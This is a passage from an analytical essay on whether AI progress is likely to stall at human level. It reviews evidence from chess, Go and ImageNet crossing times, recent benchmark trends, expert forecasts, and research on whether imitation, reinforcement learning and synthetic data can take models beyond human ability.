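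In a survey of the advantages machines could have over humans, Kaj Sotala starts from the minimum hardware that would match a brain's processing power and memory, and counts anything beyond it as an advantage for the machine. By this standard, anyone who can afford human-level AI can soon afford more than that. A system running a hundred times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in less than four days, but it would not necessarily be more intelligent. Given a hundred times as long, a good engineer would solve many problems she would otherwise have abandoned, but some people would never master quantum mechanics however long they had. The speed of machines and the ability to copy them make it very likely that they could do more intellectual work than humans, but are weaker evidence that they could have ideas that no human could.

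### From possible to achievable

Human brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible, so the claim that engineers can go further needs another argument. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) argues that more intelligent systems are very likely to be physically possible, because there is no known reason to think that brains are near the limit and machines have the advantages just described.

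Something can be physically possible and still be beyond what people can build. The exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago was possible, since it existed, but nobody will ever be able to recreate it. AI Impacts replies that the obstacles in that case do not seem to apply to intelligence. Recreating the waterfall means finding out where every drop was and putting it back there. Someone who wants an intelligent machine can accept any of the countless arrangements that work, and current training methods find such arrangements without anyone specifying them. This is a good reply, but it depends on those methods continuing to work above human level, which depends partly on whether data written by humans limits them.

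No single person is at human level if that means doing every job as well as the people who do it now. A professional violinist, for example, is rarely also a surgeon and a patent lawyer. A machine at that level would already have a wider range of skills than any person who has ever lived.

A human-level AI would also have uneven skills. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be good enough at every part of driving to replace a human driver. By the time it has mastered the hardest part, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first AI to reach human level at everything would be well above it at most things. Progress is therefore unlikely to stop at a system that resembles a capable human across the board. But the AI's weakest abilities might never rise much above human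 level, and if those included something essential to AI research, such as judging which experiments are worth running, a chain of successors could still stall.

### Tasks with little room above human skill

Some tasks have a best possible result, and people are already close to it. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In 2007, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side in draughts can guarantee a draw from the starting position. A superintelligence could not beat a player who followed their solution, though it might be better at setting traps for players who make mistakes.

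Chaotic systems set another kind of limit, because small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Greater intelligence would help little, because the accuracy of the measurements limits the forecast.

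In other tasks, better performance is possible but would add little, because a competent person already gets most of the available value. AI Impacts gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a telephone number. A machine could still do these tasks more quickly or cheaply than a person, but that alone would not make it superintelligent.

These examples are real, but they don't establish a general ceiling. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes human expertise mainly to mental simulation and pattern recognition, and examines how far the limits of prediction restrict both. It concludes that these limits exist but hardly set an upper bound on what AI could do. People forecast many things far less accurately than chaos would allow, and a planner who cannot predict events can often still prepare for several outcomes. For a chain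 of successors, the most important ceiling is the one on designing AI. Unlike draughts, AI design has no known perfect solution, and researchers keep finding better methods, so humans do not appear to be near that ceiling.

AI progress might also slow near human level because its difficulty may depend on how intelligent the builders are compared with what they are building. Martian engineers might likewise find progress getting harder as their machines approached Martian level, although neither level would be special in itself. Humans, for instance, may struggle to write tasks for a system that knows more than they do, or to recognise its best answers, as Ashby's method of search requires. The effect should be weakest in tasks that a machine can score automatically, and strongest where human judgement is the only test.

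### How long machines took to cross the human range

If human level were a natural stopping point, we might expect machines to have improved more slowly once they reached it in particular tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* and a series of shorter studies by the same group collect evidence on this. For each task, the group looked for the dates when a machine first performed about as well as a human beginner and when one first surpassed the best humans.

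| Task | Reached weak human level | Reached best human level | Years between | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Rating rose by over 650 points by 2020 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Solved in 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Continued |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | About 20 | Not measured |
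| Detecting eye disease caused by diabetes | 1996, just below expert level | 2016 | 20 | Not measured |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Continued, more slowly |

Chess offers the best test, because players have a common scale, the Elo rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program apparently had a rating of around 800, typical for a beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2851. Programs kept improving, and by July 2020 the best one had a rating of 3558. The highest rating any human has ever held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so the formula gives that program an expected score of about 0.98 points per game against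 him at his peak.

By these ratings, programs improved about as fast above human level as below it. They gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year, and about 650 in the next 14, or 47 a year. The early ratings come from charts without clear sources, and people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, so a small difference between the two rates means nothing. The ratings are still good enough to reveal a long plateau at human level, and there is no sign of one.

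*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end point because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Winning one short match does not prove that a program is the better player, but a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. The October version would therefore have been stronger than Ke Jie even if the May version could expect to win only a little over 11 percent of its games against him. The program improved this much within five months of reaching the top of the human range.

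In draughts, the evidence for the end point is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses as that point a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title without winning a game in the match. Progress ended thirteen years later because the game had been solved, which is a limit set by the game rather than by human ability.

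ImageNet gives by far the shortest crossing. The task is to name what is in a photograph, choosing from a thousand categories with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a beginner's score from five people, a group of its researchers and their friends, whose median accuracy was 81 percent, an error rate of 19 percent. Its score for a skilled human comes from the better of two trained annotators, who got 5.1 percent of the pictures wrong. One network beat the beginners in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another beat the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

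That result depends on two very small groups of people and on an unusual task, since many of the categories are dog breeds, which few people can name. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, describes a later study that allowed more than one correct label per picture and separated living things from objects. In that study, the median human scored 99 percent and the best model 95. So the three-year crossing may partly reflect how long networks took to learn dog breeds.

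The other two studies also have problems. Korzekwa (2020) lists StarCraft as reaching superhuman level in 2018, but the evidence is a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar's apparent skill also depends on whether it may issue commands faster than a human hand can. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates given are 1996 and 2016. In 1996 an algorithm detected 88 percent of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy ones, while ophthalmologists averaged 82 and 95 percent, so AI took twenty years to cover only the top of the human range.

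*AI Performance on Human Tasks* repeats this exercise for more tasks. It was meant to compare machines with beginners, average people and experts, but researchers had often tested programs only against experts. Because of this lack of data, the paper describes differences in five areas, from poker to manual dexterity, instead of measuring them.

In most of the cases above, AI took decades to go from the level of weak human performers to that of the best. Despite the studies' weaknesses, this is evidence against the popular view that AI will cross the human range almost overnight. Yudkowsky's argument that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on any scale that also includes mice suggests such a rapid transition. AI Impacts adds that people differ enormously in what they can do. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least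 ten times as much as the least productive, and in one year's Putnam mathematics competition a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

Yudkowsky also argues that because all human brains are built to nearly the same design, it should take little engineering to get from a poor one to an excellent one. AI Impacts replies that people would differ in ability however hard brains are to improve, because each generation brings new harmful mutations. How common these mutations are depends on how quickly they arise and how quickly natural selection removes them. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Human variation is therefore poor evidence about how hard it is to go beyond the best humans. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*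 (2017) takes the mutation explanation seriously but suggests that it may leave too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

The crossing times suggest that machines will spend a long time within the human range, which could easily look like a pause. An average chess player in 1980 could have watched programs struggle for years to beat masters and concluded that they had stopped improving, even though they were still getting better. But most of the sample is board games, and engineers designed most of these systems for a single task, so a system that learns many tasks at once might cross the range at a different speed.

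### Whether progress is slowing down now

Current language models perform at or above the level of skilled people on many tests, so a slowdown near human level might already be visible. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes it with a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, which allows it to compare models that did not take the same tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these values for models that held the top score:

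| Model | Date | ECI score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

Epoch AI fits a trend to many more models than these four. It found that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026, it put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress has not slowed on either set of figures.

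This is evidence against a ceiling near the level of current models, but nothing on the index marks human level, so it does not show whether the models have reached it. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model, so a constant number of points per year could correspond to gains that matter less and less in practice, or more and more. Developers also spent much more on compute each year, so progress may have been getting harder despite the steady rise.

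Individual tests are easier to relate to human ability, but they tend to stop being informative just when their results start to matter for this question. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The corrections were extensive, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Progress clearly didn't pause below the top of the test, but a test that every leading model passes can't be used to detect a pause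 beyond that level.

Whether an AI system has reached human level can depend on which people it is compared with. ARC-AGI-2, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The average person solves about 60 percent of these puzzles, though at least two people solved each one in trials. Google reported a score of 77 percent for its Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which is above the average person's score but below that of a small group of people working together.

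A month later the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5 percent. A system that was above average at inferring rules from a few pictures thus did very poorly when it had to discover them by acting. Scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 percent for Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it ran inside software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers during a game. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between developers. Whether Astra has reached human level on this test therefore depends on whether the surrounding software counts as part of the system.

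METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software work, and how often a model succeeds. It then fits a curve on which the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*.

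GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gives 214 minutes for GPT-5 and calculates that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable because the collection has too few tasks that long. Horizons were growing faster than before up to that point, but METR cannot say whether growth has slowed beyond it. It is slow and expensive to write tasks that take a person several weeks and then pay people to do them.

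The tests favour the problems that training handles best, because people build tests out of problems they can state clearly and mark reliably. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that people see the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Before there were chess programs, people assumed that playing chess required general thinking. People learned that pranksters would disable self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets only after the cars could stay in their lane. The tests that models were passing in 2023 were all tasks that a new employee could have done in the first five minutes on the job, without knowing anything about the company. METR has since answered part of this objection with longer tasks, but these also come with clear instructions and a way to check the result.

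AI could keep improving on every published test while remaining below human level at something nobody has managed to test, such as running a research programme for a year. Scores can also stop rising because the answer key is wrong for 5 percent of the questions, and someone who trusts the test would mistake this for a plateau in AI progress.

### When experts expect human-level AI

Experts disagree about how far current systems are from human level. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts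 and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, although group medians do not combine exactly.

Small changes in a survey question can move experts' forecasts of human-level AI by decades. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere surveyed more than 1,600 AI experts in 2016, and 352 replied. Their median estimate was 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but about 120 years until every occupation could be automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the estimates were 2047 and 2116, still almost seventy years apart. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of different obstacles, or they may not have had a settled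 view.

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would outperform people at particular tasks. TechHQ's *Man v. machine* reports that the experts expected this by 2024 for translating languages and by 2026 for writing school essays. Language models could write good school essays by about 2023, roughly three years earlier than the experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern, writing in 2026 that the latest benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

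Forecasts of human-level AI as a whole have more often been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 1978. According to Coefficient Giving, the earliest expert survey on the subject dates from 1973. Researchers have tended to underestimate how quickly machines would pass the next test, but also to overestimate how much of human ability the test covered, so the two kinds of error are compatible. *The AI Progress Paradox* predicted in 2023 that general AI would take decades, partly because more data and larger networks would not by themselves provide long-term memory. Models have since improved much faster than that estimate suggested, but long-term memory is still one of their clearest weaknesses.

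These forecasts are about the arrival of human-level AI, and give little direct evidence about what would happen next. But a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard would have to beat nine out of ten professionals even in its weakest occupation. Because its abilities would be uneven, it would probably be far better than every professional in many other occupations. Someone who expects AI to meet that standard therefore expects it to pass human level in much of what people do.

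## Whether training on human data caps AI at human level

Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, and then adjust it with scores that people often supply. This gives a reason to expect progress to stop at human level, even if there is nothing special about that level in itself:

1. Pretraining pushes a model towards writing what a person would have written, so at best it will write as well as people do.
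2. Raters can reward a better answer only if they can tell that it is better, so their scores cannot take the model far beyond their own understanding.
3. A system that learns only from imitation and human grading therefore ends up at human level.

If this argument is sound, today's method is not extendible in Chalmers's sense. More compute and better algorithms would make language models better imitations of people, as a more accurate scan makes a brain emulation a better copy. Steady progress so far would not be evidence against the argument, because an imitator can improve steadily until it matches what it imitates.

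### Imitating many people at once

Millions of people wrote the training text, but the first step treats it as the work of one person. A crowd can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help.

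A language model can take a vote of this kind. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it picks each token as often as its probability indicates. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose 40 percent of chess players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among four different blunders. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will play the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always near temperature 0.

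Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that the imitation argument is correct at temperature 1 if every source is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. A perfect imitator's average score is then the average of its sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best source's score. The proof doesn't apply at low temperatures.

They then trained small models on chess games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion available. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games up to 1300, and a third on games up to 1500. The models received the moves and results as text, without the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around a 1500 level, well above any player in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions,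 presumably ones in which many players blunder but in different ways.

The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer independent errors for a vote to remove. A 1000-rated player is somewhat like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same apparently doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Pooling can therefore lift a model above its sources, but only up to a limit. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

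A model can also gain from the fact that its sources know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways of outperforming every source:

- **Removing errors**, as in the chess experiment. They invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew only a fifth of them and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on texts from 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.
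- **Choosing the right source.** If lawyers write more about law than other people do, and cryptographers more about cryptography, a model that imitates whoever usually writes on a subject will be good at both. This fails where people write a lot about things they misunderstand.
- **Combining knowledge.** One expert knows which company a woman works for, and another knows where the company is based. A model that has learned both facts may be able to say where her employer is based, although neither expert could.

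Combining knowledge is the most relevant of these for research, where many discoveries connect findings from different fields. It is also the least certain, because the model has to learn a general way to combine facts instead of memorising particular combinations.

### Predicting more than the writer knew

The imitation argument also assumes that predicting a person's words takes no more knowledge than the person had. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a counterexample. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, but he never discovered the laws they follow. An AI trained to predict the next position of Mars in his journal could not do so perfectly just by knowing everything Brahe believed about planets. It would do better if it worked out the laws that Johannes Kepler later found in the same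 data.

Much of what people write, including laboratory notebooks, share prices and medical records, reports events that the writer could not have predicted. A published proof can also be hard to predict, because its author may have spent months finding a step that a model must predict from the preceding lines. A human-level mind would therefore not fully achieve the goal of predicting human text.

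However, training may not produce an insight even when its goal rewards that insight. *If Anyone Builds It* itself cites studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The models could presumably predict the orbits quite well with rules of thumb. Pretraining has no fixed ceiling at human level, but it may do little to push a model past that level when most of the text comes from people reasoning in ordinary ways.

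### Learning from results

A system that learns from the results of its own actions doesn't have to imitate anyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented the following year, instead started with only the rules and made random moves at first. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training and came up with new moves. After 40 days, it had also overtaken the version that beat Ke Jie.

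AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to choose quickly the moves it had first found by slow search. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

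AlphaGo Zero also had a better design than the original program, so the 100–0 result doesn't measure the effect of human data alone. But DeepMind trained a similar network on human games for comparison, and the self-taught program overtook it within a day. The network trained on human games still predicted professionals' moves better, even though it played worse.

Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games quickly, the rules determine the winner exactly, and a program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics and programming share some of these advantages, so developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in those fields, where an automatic check replaces a human judge.

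This also weakens the second step of the argument because recognising a solution is often much easier than finding one, as Ashby pointed out. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do. If a model finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts, a proof checker can pick out that attempt, and training on it makes similar ones more likely. Developers can do this even with problems nobody has solved, if they can check a solution.

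### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

For a language model, however, reinforcement learning starts after pretraining rather than from random play, and it can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, human text might still limit how capable the model can become.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve with one attempt and get worse with many:

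| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models (the models before this training) overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models'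 solutions, so they could already produce these solutions before the training.

By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems it could solve. This is little help to a developer whose model is already the strongest.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why models learn so little from very hard problems. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt counts according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all of a group of eight about 99 percent of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already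 sometimes solve, and little from the ones that would extend its abilities.

It can even make a model stop using approaches that work. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance*, studied a number game in which the player must reach a target using each given number once, for example 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 (4 × 7 − 9 + 5). A computer can list every solution, so they could measure exactly what share the model found. Between two stages of training, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 5 to 29 percent, while the share of all solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34 to 11 percent. Most of the loss happened at the first move. When the researchers supplied an opening that the model rarely chose, it completed a solution from that opening 21 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without help. So the model had kept much of its ability to complete these solutions but rarely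 started them. Some other combinations of training methods largely avoided this narrowing.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of arithmetic, likewise concludes that reinforcement learning changed which answers the models gave but did not reshape their internal representations of reasoning errors.

Other researchers think the training is often too short or the measure is misleading. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some tasks the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and that it improved most where the base model had been weakest. If so, the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found is partly a result of too little training on too narrow a range of problems.

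In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a simple explanation of how more reliable old skills can amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Raising each step to 70 percent increases this to about 17 percent, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from about 2 to 77 percent. If the problem took twenty steps, a model at 30 percent per step would need about 29 billion attempts on average to solve it once, so in practice it couldn't solve it. At 95 percent per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time.

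They tested this with invented systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models trained only on single operations but learned to solve problems that chained up to five of them. Their success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps. The training also made the models worse at some problems, even though their average improved.

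Cai and colleagues extended models' abilities more clearly by giving them worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of what they could solve in 256 attempts, and then resuming reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the base models did. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they solved 0.5 points fewer. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this does not show that the strongest model could improve in the same way by itself. But a developer needs only a few such solutions, and human experts could write them, at least while they can still solve the problems.

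According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills on tasks where a model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds it still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way, rather than combining skills from pretraining.

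A model may be able to pass human level just by combining steps that humans already know. Human mathematicians also make discoveries largely by putting known steps together in a new order. If a model can carry out each step humans know and reliably chain hundreds of them, it can reach results no human has reached. But the evidence from Yue and colleagues counts against the idea that a language model can improve without limit just by practising, as AlphaGo Zero seemed to. A language model needs problems it can occasionally solve, and somebody or something has to keep supplying harder ones.

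### Training on text that AI wrote

Human text is also running short, since developers have already used much of what is on the internet. Models can produce as much text as anyone wants, but a model that learns from another model's output may copy its mistakes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on text produced by the one before. Their output became steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

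For example, suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text. A sample of 1,000 words misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A model trained only on a sample without the word will never use it, and neither will any of its successors. Each generation permanently loses more rare words and unusual ideas. An AI would need such ideas to go beyond the human consensus, so this loss looks like a serious obstacle to a chain of successors.

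The obstacle depends on throwing the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two approaches: replacing the data in each generation, and adding new data to everything collected so far. In an exactly solvable statistical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every time, so after n generations the error from noise is n times as large. If the data accumulate, the added errors shrink in the proportions 1, ¼, ⅑, and so on, and their total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original error. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same difference. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

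Avoiding collapse does not guarantee improvement, though. A model that learns from all the text it generates gets no new information about which parts are right. Checking the text provides that information. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can create many mathematics problems, keep only those whose answers pass verification, and pass them on as training data for later models. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games it generated itself and did not collapse, because every game had a winner. The risk of collapse is greatest in subjects where no one can tell good output from bad.

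### Going beyond the best human data

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* in 2026. The paper examines whether a shortage of good data could stop self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more chips. Its author looked for strong bottlenecks and found two that should slow the process.

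One limit is what the analysis calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have made. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, paying specialists for demonstrations and asking models to rebuild existing software. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods all draw on skill that already exists. To train a system better than every expert, someone has to create demonstrations or tasks better than any expert could supply.

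Training on human data probably doesn't cap AI at human level, because AI can also produce training data. A model can spend a long time on a problem, and developers can then train its successor to give an answer of the same quality quickly. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way from the moves its search chose. Models can also write new training problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. However, making this data takes more compute and effort than collecting data from people.

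The other bottleneck is the difficulty of learning techniques that no human has written about, which the author calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, the only material to learn from will be that AI's own description. People can often master a new technique from one paper and some practice, but current training methods need far more examples. An AI could therefore match human researchers on techniques it learned from human writing and fall behind them on techniques it invented. It could write a large body of teaching material for its successor or find a more efficient way to learn, but both take time.

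According to Forethought, these delays would not stop acceleration because they apply at every stage. If, without them, the first improvement would take 12 months and each later one would take half as long as the last, then delays that make every stage 50 percent longer would change the stages to 18 months, 9 months and 4.5 months. The first improvement comes later, but progress still speeds up. The author would be surprised if the two bottlenecks together made the whole process take more than twice as long.

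The conclusion depends on the costs staying roughly the same. The right-hand column of this table shows what would happen if they instead doubled a stage's length at first, and the multiplier itself then doubled at each stage:

| Stage | No extra cost | Every stage takes 50% longer | The multiplier doubles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months |
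| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |

In that case there would be no acceleration, and a faster-growing cost would make each stage longer than the last. The costs might grow because human data may become less useful as AI moves further from what people know, and because the answers may take longer to check. They might also shrink, because an AI that learned as efficiently as people do would need far fewer examples of each new technique. The author expects AI to learn that efficiently eventually. Nobody has measured either tendency, so "roughly the same" is a guess, and the table's assumption that stages would otherwise get shorter is also disputed.

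Forethought also concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may really come from better data. Forecasts that extrapolate this progress would then be too optimistic about progress above the human-quality ceiling. Forethought replies that developers are already close to the ceiling in many areas, and that if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small. This is a sensible test, but it would need separate figures for gains from better data and gains from better algorithms.

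A shortage of data could also prevent AI from taking over AI research. The author accepts that it might cause significant delay, because researchers rarely write down how they choose a promising experiment. Transformer quotes Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, who believes this problem will slow the whole process. Researchers also learn skills on the job, such as running huge computer clusters and coordinating many projects. Recording them at work would take months before anyone knew whether the recordings were useful. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says his work needs experts who are very scarce. These objections concern particular skills that AI lacks, and none shows that AI could never acquire them. Most of the people Transformer describes disagree about how many years this would take.

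### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun makes a more basic objection to language models. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people know, because people learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it and acting in it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which adds up to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes over that time. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data and would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. Yet training on that text alone doesn't enable a system to clear a table, which a four-year-old can do.

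LeCun also argues that producing an answer one token at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent for 5,000. He thinks that human-level AI will need an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions and choose among them, and that it should learn this model largely from video.

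The calculation about errors assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and some now complete software tasks that take people many hours, which would be almost impossible if errors only accumulated. The comparison of data is also less decisive than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any of it. Still, the objection fits some of the evidence. The models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested were much worse at reasoning about images than at verbal tasks, and robots are far behind chatbots.

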